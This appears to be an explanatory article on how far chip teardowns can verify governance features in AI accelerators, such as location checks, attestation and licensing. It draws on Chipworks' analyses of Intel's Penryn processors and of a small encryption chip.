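# What chip teardowns can and cannot confirm about governance features in AI accelerators

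## The claims made about AI chips, and what it means to take a chip apart

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for video games). Developers train the largest models on many thousands of these chips at once, and very few companies can supply them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Nvidia for design and the Taiwanese firm TSMC for manufacture. Because developers need so many chips from so few suppliers, chips are one of the few parts of AI development that a government can control. They also have a physical location, unlike data and algorithms, which are easily copied.

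The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but enforcement is hard once a chip has been exported. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Cases like this have led researchers and legislators to propose building checks into the chips themselves. They have also led to a growing number of claims about what a chip contains, including that it will start only with approved software, that it can show which country it is in, that it accurately counts the work it does, and that it has no hidden remote off-switch.

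A teardown means taking a product or chip apart to find out what it contains and how its maker built it. Anyone who owns a chip and has the right equipment can do one. How much a teardown can settle depends on the claim being checked and on where in the chip the evidence is.

### The parts of a chip

A buyer handles the chip's package, a protective housing with electrical contacts that join the chip to a circuit board. The package holds one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Transistors at the surface of the silicon act as switches. A voltage on a part of the transistor called the gate controls whether current flows through the silicon next to it. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

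Layers of metal wiring above a chip's transistors connect them to one another. Insulating material separates the layers, and small vertical connections called vias run through it. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, by Torrance and James, gives measurements for a Texas Instruments phone chip from 2009 or shortly before. It had seven metal layers, each between 0.15 and 1.4 micrometres thick. Some of the insulating films were 47 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) thick, and the insulator at the transistor gates was 2.2 nm thick. The chip belonged to the 65 nm process node. A process node is the name of a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips.

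A chip's layout is the geometric pattern of transistors and wires on each layer, and its netlist is the list of components and the connections between them. Neither changes after the chip leaves the factory. If a chip's behaviour depended only on its layout, good enough images would in principle be sufficient to work out everything it does.

A chip's behavior also depends on its firmware, stored keys and settings. Firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip, and the maker can often change it after the sale. Stored keys are secret numbers a chip uses to sign messages and prove its identity. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the factory fuses a private signing key into each of the company's current GPUs, and neither software nor firmware ever has access to it. Some settings are permanent. A chip can contain microscopic fuses that cannot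 be restored once blown, so a single action after manufacture can switch a feature on or off for good.

Even an ordinary, reversible setting can greatly change how much access a chip gives an outsider. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode, which shields a customer's data from whoever owns the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the full version of this mode disables the counters that measure the chip's activity and closes a port that engineers use for debugging. A second mode, for software developers, keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. An image of the chip's wiring would look the same in either mode.

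### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or tied to AI hardware that helps someone monitor, verify or enforce a rule about its use. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) calls these features "on-chip governance mechanisms"; the think tank's December paper uses the newer term. The iPhone already uses such a mechanism to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The December paper also cites a standard cautionary tale, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which its promoters offered as a security device but which contained a back door for government officials.

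The proposals for AI chips come in four main types.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a "ping" from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time *t*, the chip can be no further away than *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. With a well-placed server, the limit can be enough to show that a chip is not in China without revealing its address. The chip has to sign its reply with its own key, since otherwise another machine could answer for it. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version with several dozen servers would cost under a million dollars. Nvidia already offers optional software that uses this kind of delay, and PC Guide's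 *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* likens its accuracy to that of looking up an internet address. The Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location check compulsory for exported chips, was still a bill in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved firmware. On Nvidia's GPUs, the hardware checks at start-up that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature, loads it only if it does, and then prevents changes until the next reset. Attestation lets an outsider check the result. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration, signs the measurements, and sends them to a remote service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass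 or a fail. Both secure boot and attestation depend on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys.

Customers can buy all of this today. Nertney and Mandakolathur described support for confidential computing on up to eight GPUs at once in August 2025, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet extend to several chips. A large training run uses thousands. A bigger limit for governance is that Nvidia openly treats "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Its engineers designed the system for a customer who distrusts the cloud company, whereas an export regulator distrusts the customer, who has the chip on a bench and as much time as needed. Nvidia also supplies the key, the reference values and the service that compares them, so a passed check is worth less to a party that does not trust Nvidia.

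Usage logs are supposed to record how much computing a chip has done, so that a developer can show that a training run stayed under a legal threshold. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But Nvidia included them for debugging, and people can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a log that has to resist cheating. They are also unavailable in full confidential mode. Stronger designs have been proposed but not built. One puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor all the data going in and out. Another, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the die, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would need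 400 million transistors, or half of one per cent of those in an H100. Ansari accepts the arithmetic but suspects that 40,000 per block is too few once designers add protection against physical attack.

Finally, a chip could require a licence to operate, which would expire after a set time or a set amount of work. Without a new licence, the chip would slow down or stop. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its performance. Intel already provides a commercial precedent by selling processors with extra features that customers can pay to unlock. CNAS insists that such a licence is not a remote off-switch that someone can press at will, but this may not reassure buyers, since the issuer can refuse to renew the licence.

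O'Gara and colleagues add checks on which accelerators share a cluster, and CNAS adds limits on how many accelerators may exchange data at high speed. Ansari's taxonomy is the widest of these surveys, with 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates each on a four-step readiness scale and sometimes gives two variants of one mechanism different ratings. The table below keeps those ratings and groups the mechanisms by location.

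| Ansari's rating | Outside the chip | In the chip or its firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification in cooperative data centres; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; on-site inspection; cloud access control; export controls; licensing through reports to a regulator | None |
| Near-term | Workload classification that withstands evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; limits on networking outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies | Location checks in software; attestation using existing commercial features |
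| Requires R&D | None | Metering of computation; attestation of workloads; proof of training; records from a guarantee processor; attestation that withstands states; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that start only with several parties' keys; limits on chip-to-chip networking |

The measures that Ansari considers ready are all outside the chip, while those that still need research are all inside it. The ratings date from April 2026, and one is already out of date. At the end of November, Nvidia said that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to run its location-checking software, which by then monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The other features in the right-hand column are further from ready. CNAS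 estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security, and Ansari allows another four years for the new chips to spread. There is therefore not yet a finished metering or licensing feature for a teardown to find.

Both sources also rely on physical inspection more than the term "on-chip" might suggest. CNAS's January report proposes, as an early step, making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent mark. It describes this as adequate where someone can inspect the hardware occasionally. Ansari arrives at much the same standard for rival states and mentions cross-sections of chips as one way to find the marks.

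### Six kinds of claim

If a chipmaker tells a regulator that its accelerators report which country they are in, it is making several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

Some claims are about *provenance*, meaning who made the chip and with what process. For example, a claim might be that TSMC made a particular Nvidia die on the process node given in the data sheet. Other claims are about *presence*, meaning whether the chip contains a named block. For example, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the H100's generation and the one after it) have a root of trust on the die.

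A claim of *absence* holds that a chip contains nothing hidden, as in Nvidia's public denial that its chips contain backdoors. This is harder to prove than the presence of a block, which a single sighting can confirm. An examiner would have to search everywhere a hidden circuit could be, among 80 billion transistors in the H100's case, and recognise it on sight. Ansari thinks that a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging is a more serious threat from a state than attacks on individual chips, because it would appear in every chip of the production run.

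*Function* is whether a block does what its maker says it does. Nvidia's claim that secure boot lets the GPU run only authenticated firmware is a claim about function. An analyst might find the signature-checking circuit where the documents show it and still not know whether it handles every case correctly. Such flaws are fairly common in security hardware. Ansari lists several that researchers found in SGX, an older Intel feature for protecting code and data inside a processor, which had long been in chips on sale.

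A claim about *state* is that this particular unit holds the stated firmware, keys and settings. Attestation is designed to check this. When an H100 passes the check, the result applies to that H100 at that moment. A claim about *population* is that other units are the same. In its May 2026 announcement of Fleet Intelligence, the software with the location check, Nvidia wrote that daily checks ensure that "every GPU in the fleet has known-good configuration". Nvidia can try to support that claim by querying every enrolled GPU in turn. Someone with a microscope has one chip, or a handful, and has to argue from those to the rest. Proposals to inspect sampled chips under a treaty face the same difficulty.

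The chipmaker's claim about location depends on nearly all of these. The chip must contain the signing key and the circuits that protect it, and the software must calculate the distance correctly. The unit being checked must be running that software, with no hidden way to bypass it. The other units must match too, because a smuggler could use just the ones that don't. Provenance matters least, unless the chip is counterfeit.

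### Four levels of analysis

Companies were taking chips apart for money long before anyone wanted to use chips to regulate AI. Torrance and James worked for one of these companies, Chipworks in Ottawa, and their 2009 paper describes the trade. It identifies two groups of customers: manufacturers who wanted technical information, often about a competitor's product, and people who wanted evidence about patents. It does not list regulators as customers. What a customer received depended on how deeply the analysts examined the chip, and the paper distinguishes four levels of analysis.

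In a product teardown, analysts take the product apart, photograph the boards and identify the components. This produces a list of parts, and sometimes an estimate of what they cost. It can also reveal details that aren't on the labels. When Chipworks opened an iPod nano, optical and X-ray images showed that each of its 64-gigabit memory chips was two stacked packages with four dies in each.

System analysis examines how the device behaves, including its timing, its signal paths and what its software does. It is the only one of the four levels at which analysts can observe a chip in operation. They can trace the connections on a circuit board, or attach probes to a working device and record its signals. They can also study the firmware if they can get access to it.

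Process analysis reveals a chip's structure and materials, which give a good idea of how the manufacturer made it. Analysts mostly cut through the die and examine the cut face. They use electron microscopes, which show features too small to see with light. Scanning electron microscopes show surfaces, and transmission electron microscopes look through very thin slices. Other instruments identify the chemical elements. Torrance and James described this elemental analysis as "counting atoms" in 2009, when gate insulators were already only 1.2 to 1.5 nm thick.

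Circuit extraction recovers the chip's design as a netlist and schematics. It begins with delayering, or removing the chip's layers one at a time so that each can be imaged. Software stitches together thousands of pictures per layer and aligns the layers, and then engineers or image-recognition programs mark every wire and component. A speck of dust on the die can spoil an image, and the recognition software makes mistakes, so analysts check the result for signs of error, such as wires that lead nowhere. In 2009 the hardest jobs were 45 nm chips with up to 12 layers of metal and hundreds of millions of logic gates, and Torrance and James wrote that each new generation was harder than the last. Extraction also destroys the die, so the chip can't be run afterward.

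## Chipworks' analysis of Intel's 45 nm Penryn chips, 2007 to 2008

Process analysis is enough for a customer who only wants to know how a rival makes its chips, and it costs much less than extracting a whole circuit's netlist. Chipworks' analysis of Penryn, Intel's code name for its first 45 nm processors, is a well-documented example. Intel's engineers published their own account of the process at about the same time, so readers can compare it with Chipworks' findings.

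### Chipworks and its customers

Terry Ludlow founded Chipworks in Ottawa in 1992, according to the IT History Society. Three years earlier, he had helped form another Ottawa lab, Semiconductor Insights, which began as a reverse engineering team spun out of a memory-design company, according to TechInsights' own history. The two labs competed for about 25 years, the Ottawa Business Journal reported. Semiconductor Insights renamed itself TechInsights and kept that name when it merged with Chipworks in June 2016. TechInsights (2016) said the two firms' clients included 37 of the 50 largest owners of US patents. The merged company later took apart Huawei's chips.

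IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Detectives*, written when chipmakers were approaching line widths of 180 nm, reports that a typical project cost between $10,000 and $50,000 and that a six-month full circuit extraction could cost $250,000. The head of competitor analysis at the memory maker Micron paid Chipworks about $70,000 for a full schematic and estimated that doing it in-house would cost two or three times as much. Most of the labs' work concerned patents. Motorola's licensing chief said that an infringement claim without proof "really isn't going to go very far". The US and Canadian governments were also customers of Semiconductor Insights, though the article does not say what they bought.

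Chipworks had Penryn processors in its labs by 29 October 2007, before Intel launched them in November. It was already taking orders for two reports, one on the chip's structure and one on its transistors, according to Electronic Design's *Chipworks Checks Out Intel's Penryn Processors* (2007). Dick James, Chipworks' senior technology analyst, presented some of the findings in December at an evening event during the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a chip engineering conference in Washington. In March 2008, *Intel pushes lithography limits, co-optimizes design/layout/process at 45nm* (James, 2008) gave a fuller public account, describing the analysis of a Xeon, Intel's server version of the chip. The analysis therefore dates from autumn 2007, although people often use the article's date.

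### Why chip teardowns are lawful

In the United States, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a chip's layout the exclusive right to reproduce it. The Act calls the layout a "mask work", after the masks that carry the pattern for each layer. A lab that photographs a chip layer by layer is arguably reproducing the mask work, but the Act allows reproduction "solely for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating" the ideas in it (*Limitation on exclusive rights*, U.S. Code, 2023). The person who does the analysis may also use the results in an original design. Torrance and James note similar laws in Japan and the European Union.

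The exception applies without the chipmaker's consent, which matters to anyone checking a chipmaker's claims independently. It does not excuse theft. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a crime, and IEEE Spectrum reports that labs therefore screen their clients and analyse only products bought on the open market. Screening can fail, as it did when Semiconductor Insights, in its early years, analysed satellite television cards for a client who was passing the results to a seller of illegal copies. The client went to prison and the lab paid a fine of 125,000 Canadian dollars.

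### What was new in Penryn

A thin insulating film separates a transistor's gate from the silicon beneath it. For almost 40 years, chipmakers had based this film on silicon dioxide and made the gate from silicon, according to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008). Each generation needed a thinner film. By 45 nm, the old materials would have required a film about 1 nm thick, or roughly three layers of atoms, according to Don Scansen's *Intel's 45-nm high-k metal-gate process* (2007). Electrons leak easily through a film that thin. Scansen was an analyst at Semiconductor Insights, which was examining Penryn at the same time as Chipworks.

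Intel changed both materials, using a hafnium compound for the insulator and metal for the gate. A hafnium-based insulator can be thicker while giving the gate the same control over the current. The choice of metals affects the voltage at which each transistor switches. Intel did not want rivals to know which metals it used, and when it announced the technology in January 2007, it said they remained secret.

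### What the microscopes showed

Process analysts rely mainly on cross-sections and on scanning and transmission electron microscopes, with the transmission type showing finer detail. They most often identify materials by measuring the X-rays that a sample gives off under the microscope's beam, since each element emits X-rays at its own set of energies. A scanning capacitance microscope maps the doping, the small amounts of other elements that make parts of the silicon conduct.

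The small features at 45 nm required more powerful instruments. James wrote in *Silicon Chip Teardown to the Atomic Scale*, a 2010 conference abstract, that a scanning microscope could show a chip's essential structure at the start of the decade. By 2010, he wrote, high-resolution transmission microscopy was "obligatory", and a 25 nm gate was fewer than 70 silicon atoms long.

At the December event James gave some of the details that Intel had withheld. Solid State Technology's *IEDM shows real details of materials technology, devices* (2008) lists tantalum, titanium nitride, titanium aluminium and aluminium in the gates. The chip has two kinds of transistor, pMOS and nMOS. According to the March article, the pMOS gate has the mottled look of titanium nitride, while the nMOS gate has an aluminium fill. Scansen instead described titanium nitride in the nMOS gate and an alloyed version of it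 in the pMOS gate. Two experienced labs published different accounts of the same few nanometres of metal within months of each other, though they agreed that the insulator contained hafnium and that the gates were metal.

Most of James's article is about the layout, so most of its images show the chip from directly above. James compared the Xeon with Yonah, an Intel processor from the previous 65 nm generation, starting at the third metal layer and working down to the gates. The pictures come from the memory array, a block of identical storage cells that holds data close to the processor and takes up nearly half of the chip. The Xeon's wires had crisper edges than Yonah's at every metal level, even though they were smaller and Intel was still using "dry" printing equipment while other manufacturers were moving to a method that prints through a film of water.

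The gate ends were almost square in the memory array but more rounded elsewhere on the die. James concluded that Intel had specially tuned the array's transistors. An analyst who looked only at the memory would have been wrong about the gates on the rest of the chip.

James was most surprised by how many of the chip's lines did nothing. Factories polish each layer flat before adding the next, and they have long put small squares of unused metal in empty areas to keep the polishing even. In the Xeon, Intel instead put dummy lines in every position where the circuit did not need a working wire. The gate level was similar, with regular columns of metal strips running across the logic area. Where the design needed a transistor, the column broke to leave a working gate and then continued as a dummy. James had never seen dummy metal so extensive, so dense or so low in the wiring. James identified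 the dummy lines by their shade in the scanning microscope, which was a darker grey than that of the working lines.

### Checking Intel's numbers

Intel had published dimensions for the new process, so the labs could compare them with their own measurements. Mistry, Allen and colleagues presented most of these dimensions at the December conference in *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors, Strained Silicon*.

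| Feature | Intel's figure | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest pitch, first metal layer | 160 nm | Closer to 150 nm (Chipworks) |
| Pitch, second metal layer | 160 nm | 158 nm (Semiconductor Insights) |
| Shortest gate | 35 nm | About 42 nm (Chipworks) |
| Gate insulator | Equivalent to 1.0 nm of silicon dioxide | About 1.1 nm of silicon dioxide plus 1.2 to 2.0 nm of hafnium compound (Chipworks) |

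The pitch of a set of parallel wires is the width of one wire plus the gap to the next. James found the tightest pitch on the first metal layer in some crowded logic cells, and put it "closer to 150nm than the announced 160nm". *The state-of-the-art in Semiconductor Reverse Engineering at Chipworks* (Torrance, 2009), a talk on the company's methods, gives the accuracy of its electron microscopes as plus or minus 5%. If the reading was exactly 150 nm, the true pitch was between about 143 and 158 nm, just below Intel's number. But a reading of 154 nm would also be closer to 150 than to 160, and its range would include Intel's number. The published wording therefore suggests, but does not prove, that Intel packed some wires more tightly than it had announced.

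The article gives the pitch on the third metal layer as 160 nm, which favours James. If Chipworks also measured that pitch itself with the same microscope, a calibration error is an unlikely explanation, because it would have shrunk both numbers by the same proportion.

It also matters whether a measurement is above or below the maker's figure. Intel's 160 nm was a minimum, so one confirmed measurement of more tightly spaced wires anywhere on the die would contradict it. A wider measurement is much weaker evidence. When Chipworks (2014) examined a later Intel chip, it measured a pitch of 54 nm where Intel had quoted 52 nm. It said the difference was within measurement error and that it might not have cut through the most tightly packed part of the die. Chipworks' gate length of 42 nm is similarly weak evidence against Intel's 35 nm. The 20% difference is too large for a 5% calibration error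 to explain, but the lab may have missed the shortest gates or measured between different points.

The insulator needs some arithmetic. Intel's figure is an equivalent oxide thickness, meaning the thickness of plain silicon dioxide that would have the same electrical effect. If the film has a layer of silicon dioxide of thickness *t*₁ under a hafnium layer of thickness *t*₂, then

equivalent thickness = *t*₁ + *t*₂ × (*k*₁ / *k*₂)

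where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the dielectric constants of the two materials, which measure how strongly each responds to an electric field. The constant for the hafnium compound is much the larger, so that layer adds only a fraction of its real thickness. The silicon dioxide counts in full, though, and by Chipworks' measurement it was already 1.1 nm. The total has to be above Intel's 1.0 nm whatever the exact value of *k*₂. James told the audience that "it depends on how you do the rounding". Scansen also thought that the equivalent thickness had gone up slightly from Intel's previous generation, when the industry's aim was to bring it down.

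Despite these discrepancies, a lab could still tell one Intel generation from the next. Intel's closest spacing between gates fell from 220 nm at the 65 nm node to 160 nm at the 45 nm node, a drop of 27%, far larger than the microscopes' error. Comparing manufacturers is harder. Scansen's lab had also examined a Panasonic chip with the same node name, 45 nm, and found a minimum metal pitch of 138 nm, well below Penryn's. Panasonic's chip still had traditional gates. At the end of 2007, hafnium and metal gates identified a processor as Intel's much more reliably than any single dimension did.

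### Where the evidence ran out

James acknowledges flaws in the images. Some of the lines in the image of the Xeon's second metal layer had moved while the lab was preparing the sample. At the gate level, the scanning microscope could not distinguish the metal gates from the spacers, the thin insulating walls on either side of them, so the edges of the gates were not visible. A layer of tungsten wiring in the same sample made the image even harder to interpret. Chipworks had to take new images with a transmission microscope, which showed the spacers faintly around each gate. One of Torrance's "rules" for the trade, "Sometimes we don't know what we see!", covers problems of this kind.

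Intel first formed each gate out of silicon as a placeholder for the high-temperature steps, then removed the silicon and filled the space with metal. James wanted to compare the shape of the finished gates with that of the placeholders, but a finished Xeon contains no placeholders, so the comparison relied on Intel's own photograph. Five of the article's 15 figures came from Intel.

Chipworks also needed Intel's help to understand the layout. The lab had seen the dummy lines in the autumn, but James writes that the reasons for them became clear only after two talks by Intel engineers in December. One was by Kelin Kuhn, whose *Reducing Variation in Advanced Logic Technologies* explains that dummy features make the pattern more even, which evens out the temperature when the factory heats the wafer and so makes the transistors more alike. Square gate ends serve a similar purpose, because rounded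 ends vary in shape from one transistor to the next. The microscope images fit these explanations, but they would probably fit others too. James had no reason to doubt Intel's engineers on this point, but a regulator checking whether a chipmaker had hidden something would be relying on an explanation from the company under suspicion.

Kuhn had said before the conference that many details of the printing method would stay proprietary, as Vogler reported. James therefore had to work back from the finished pattern to the steps that might have made it, and his wording was uncertain. He wrote that "it seems" Intel used two masks of a particular kind on the first metal layer, but called this only "possible" on the second and third.

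For the gates, readers can compare James's reasoning with a description that Intel published later in 2008. Intel had already said that it printed the gates in two steps, a technique called double patterning. James began with the standard formula for the smallest feature that a printing tool can make,

smallest feature = *k*₁ × λ / NA

in which λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes the range of angles over which the lens gathers light, and *k*₁ (a different quantity from the dielectric constant above) covers everything else about the process. James reasoned that double patterning eases the limit on *k*₁ because the gates can be further apart in each step. That would be true if each step printed some of the gates. But Auth, Cappellani and colleagues, in *45nm High-k + Metal Gate Strain-Enhanced Transistors*, describe a different sequence. Intel printed all the gate lines in the first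 step, as long continuous stripes no closer than 160 nm apart, and used a second mask to cut them into pieces.

James had described the pattern correctly, including the columns that break and continue, but the explanation of how Intel produced it appears to have been wrong, or at least incomplete. Different sequences of steps can leave almost the same pattern, and the images alone did not show which one Intel had used.

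### Which claims the analysis could support

The Penryn analysis is most useful as evidence of provenance. It could show that the die came from a process with hafnium insulators and metal gates, and that its dimensions were close to those Intel had announced for 45 nm. Chipworks already knew who had made the chip, but IEEE Spectrum describes a case in which a Japanese company wanted to find out who was making copies of its video game cartridges. Semiconductor Insights cut up some of the copies, compared them with similar devices in its library, and identified the factory from its characteristic manufacturing practices. The manufacturer said it had not known the chips were copies and agreed to stop making them. The method relied on the lab's library, which would not have included devices from a new factory.

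The analysis could also confirm that some features were present, such as the metals in the gates and the large memory array, which is easy to recognise from its repeating pattern. It was much less useful for small functional blocks. James mentions that Intel puts ring oscillators, small test circuits that monitor transistor speed, into all its products, but he takes this from Kuhn's paper, and the article does not show one in the Xeon. A block that stores a secret key would pose a similar problem. A process analyst might photograph it without knowing what it was, because nobody had traced its wiring.

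For the same reason, the work could not show that something was absent from the chips. James's article has ten figures from Chipworks' own microscopes, while quad-core Penryn processors have up to 820 million transistors, according to CRN's *Life Starts At 45nm With Intel's Penryn Chips*. The lab looked for typical and interesting features of the manufacturing process. It did not search the whole die for circuits that should not have been there, and it had no trusted copy of the layout with which to identify them.

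The article reports no tests of what the processor does, and its data on leakage and speed come from Intel. Chipworks' separate report on the transistors might show a customer how well individual switches work, but a processor with a backdoor could have excellent transistors. The article also does not cover the state of the particular chip, such as its firmware, stored keys and blown fuses.

James generalises from the Xeon to all chips made on Intel's 45 nm process. This was reasonable for Chipworks' customers, because they wanted to know what Intel's factories could do and Intel had no obvious motive to build a few processors differently from the rest. Someone who suspects a chipmaker of altering selected chips cannot assume that one chip represents the others.

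## Chipworks' full reading of a small encryption chip, 2009

Chipworks' public work on Penryn did not include tracing the chip's wiring. Torrance and James end their 2009 paper with a project that went further. Chipworks set out to understand a whole chip, build a model of it and run the model in simulation.

The chip was a custom part with 12,000 gates of digital logic, plus analogue circuits, built-in memory and encryption hardware. (A gate here is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, such as AND.) Torrance and James do not name the chip or the customer. A test file in Torrance's slides is dated 20 January 2009, so the work was probably recent when Torrance presented it that September. The chip communicated with the rest of its system in an encrypted format that Chipworks did not know, so the engineers could not just send it commands and watch what happened.

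### From the package to a schematic

Chipworks began by connecting probes to the working chip in its original system, switching the system on and recording the chip's input and output signals. It later tested the model by running it on the recorded inputs and checking the results against the recorded outputs.

The dissection started only then. Labs usually dissolve a plastic package in acid, which leaves the die undamaged. If the chip is unfamiliar, they cut one sample in cross-section to learn each layer's material and thickness, then choose a suitable delayering method. By 2009 a modern lab had over a hundred delayering recipes, according to Torrance and James.

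Torrance explained that a lab needs several copies of a chip because it prepares a separate sample for each level. A chip with six layers of metal takes eight samples: six for the metal, one for the transistor gates and one for the silicon beneath. The resulting netlist is a composite of several chips, which the lab assumes to be identical. If someone had altered only a few units in a shipment, an altered chip might contribute just one layer to the composite.

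Light microscopes could resolve the smallest features of chips down to the 250 nm process node, but labs needed electron microscopes for nodes of 180 nm and smaller. By 2009 the photography was automatic with both kinds of microscope, so engineers could set it up in the evening and have a whole layer photographed by morning.

Annotation means marking the wires and components on the images. Software can do part of this work for digital logic, because designers build it from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for common gates. Once an engineer has identified one copy of a cell, software can search for the others. Chipworks' own software then used the finished annotations to produce a netlist and a "flat" schematic, which shows each component in the same relative position as on the die.

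A flat schematic of 12,000 gates is nearly unreadable, so experienced analysts have to regroup the components into meaningful blocks, often with help from data sheets, patents and published block diagrams. Chipworks did only part of this work. It organised the memory circuits completely, grouped the main registers (small stores that each hold one number) and labelled a few of the major buses (bundles of wires that carry data between blocks). At that point it had every connection in the digital logic but had not yet worked out what every gate was for.

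### How Chipworks caught its mistakes

One missed connection can change what a circuit computes, and there are many chances to miss one in a job this size. Some errors are easy to find because they produce a circuit that no factory would make or no designer would draw. Torrance and James list features below the minimum size, vias with no wire attached, gates with unconnected inputs, outputs shorted together, and shorted power supplies, all of which software can search for.

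These rules cannot catch a mistake that still leaves a plausible circuit, such as two neighbouring wires with their ends swapped. For this project Chipworks annotated the entire chip twice and compared the results. The comparison would expose a slip by one annotator, but probably not a flaw in the image, such as a speck of dust over a via, because it could mislead both annotators.

Under the rules, analysts also treat anything strange as their own error, which is sensible when the chip comes from an ordinary manufacturer. Someone looking for deliberate tampering would have to be more careful, because a wire that seems to lead nowhere might really be on the chip, and correcting it as an error would remove the evidence.

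Torrance told the audience that complete accuracy is often not essential, since most clients care mainly about a circuit's structure and need only approximate transistor sizes. But Chipworks wanted this netlist to run, which requires much greater accuracy.

### Where the simulation stopped matching

The engineers fed the recorded inputs into the simulated circuit and compared its outputs with those of the real chip. According to Torrance, they matched "up to a point" and not at all after that. The chip had probably started to encrypt its replies, using keys that were stored in its memory and missing from the simulation. Torrance took the earlier agreement as a sign that the netlist was at least fairly accurate.

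The chip had three types of memory, and an analyst could read stored data from images of only one, the read-only memory, where the factory writes the data into the chip's physical pattern. The SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so there was nothing to recover. The keys were in EEPROM, electrically rewritable memory that keeps its data without power. EEPROM stores each bit as trapped electric charge, which a picture of the wiring does not show.

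Chipworks also read the protected memory. With its contents added to the model, the simulated outputs matched the recordings.

The analysts then used the working model to understand the parts of the chip they had not yet explained. They had noticed a 56-bit register, which matches the length of a key in DES, an old US encryption standard. When they ran the simulation and watched the nearby buses, they saw keys arrive from the memory and the standard DES algorithm run. Torrance and James write that being able to observe any point inside the simulated circuit allowed the analysts to understand all the commands the chip could execute.

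### What it took to confirm the function

Chipworks recovered the circuit from images, but the circuit alone behaved like the chip only until its behaviour depended on the keys. Without recordings of the live chip, the engineers might not have known that anything was missing. They would have had a netlist that passed its rule checks and agreed with a second annotation, but no independent evidence of what the real chip did. They could confirm its function because they could check the circuit, the memory contents and the live behaviour against one another.

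Even so, the match covers only the inputs that Chipworks recorded. A circuit activated only by a rare command would have stayed inactive in both the recordings and the simulation, so the two would still have agreed, even if the circuit had been annotated incorrectly. An examiner could search for such a circuit by tracing every gate in the netlist, but that is separate work. A trusted copy of the intended layout would make the search easier, because the examiner could look for differences without understanding the whole design. The claim to have understood every command is believable for 12,000 gates, although Torrance and James do not explain how they made sure that their list of commands was complete.

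An inspector who wanted to repeat this with an AI accelerator would need the chip's firmware, stored keys and settings. Anyone who reads a chip's signing key can sign as that chip, so even a chipmaker with nothing to hide would have good reason to refuse access to the keys.

### The difference in size

Nvidia began shipping systems with its Rubin GPU in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Nvidia says the GPU has 336 billion transistors on two dies, about four times as many as the H100.

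The 2009 paper counts gates, so a comparison needs an assumption about how many transistors are in each. A simple gate with two inputs usually takes four. On that assumption the encryption chip's logic had 12,000 × 4 = 48,000 transistors, and

336,000,000,000 / 48,000 = 7,000,000

The Rubin GPU therefore has about seven million times as many transistors. This ratio is rough, because many gates need more than four transistors and the count of 48,000 excludes the encryption chip's memory and analogue circuits. At eight transistors per gate, the ratio would be 3.5 million.

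This size comparison is not an estimate of the work involved, which does not grow in proportion to the number of transistors because a GPU is very repetitive. Rubin has 224 copies of its main processing block, and an analyst who understood one would not need to work out the others from scratch. Repetition helps less in showing that a circuit is absent, because a hidden circuit could be in any one of the copies.

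A security feature can be much smaller than the chip around it. Each security block in James Petrie's proposal has 40,000 transistors, slightly fewer than the logic that Chipworks read in full. Size alone would not prevent an inspector who knew where the block was from reading it. But its wires would be far finer than those in older chips, and the inspector would still have to show that nothing elsewhere on the die could bypass it.

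### Automating the analysis

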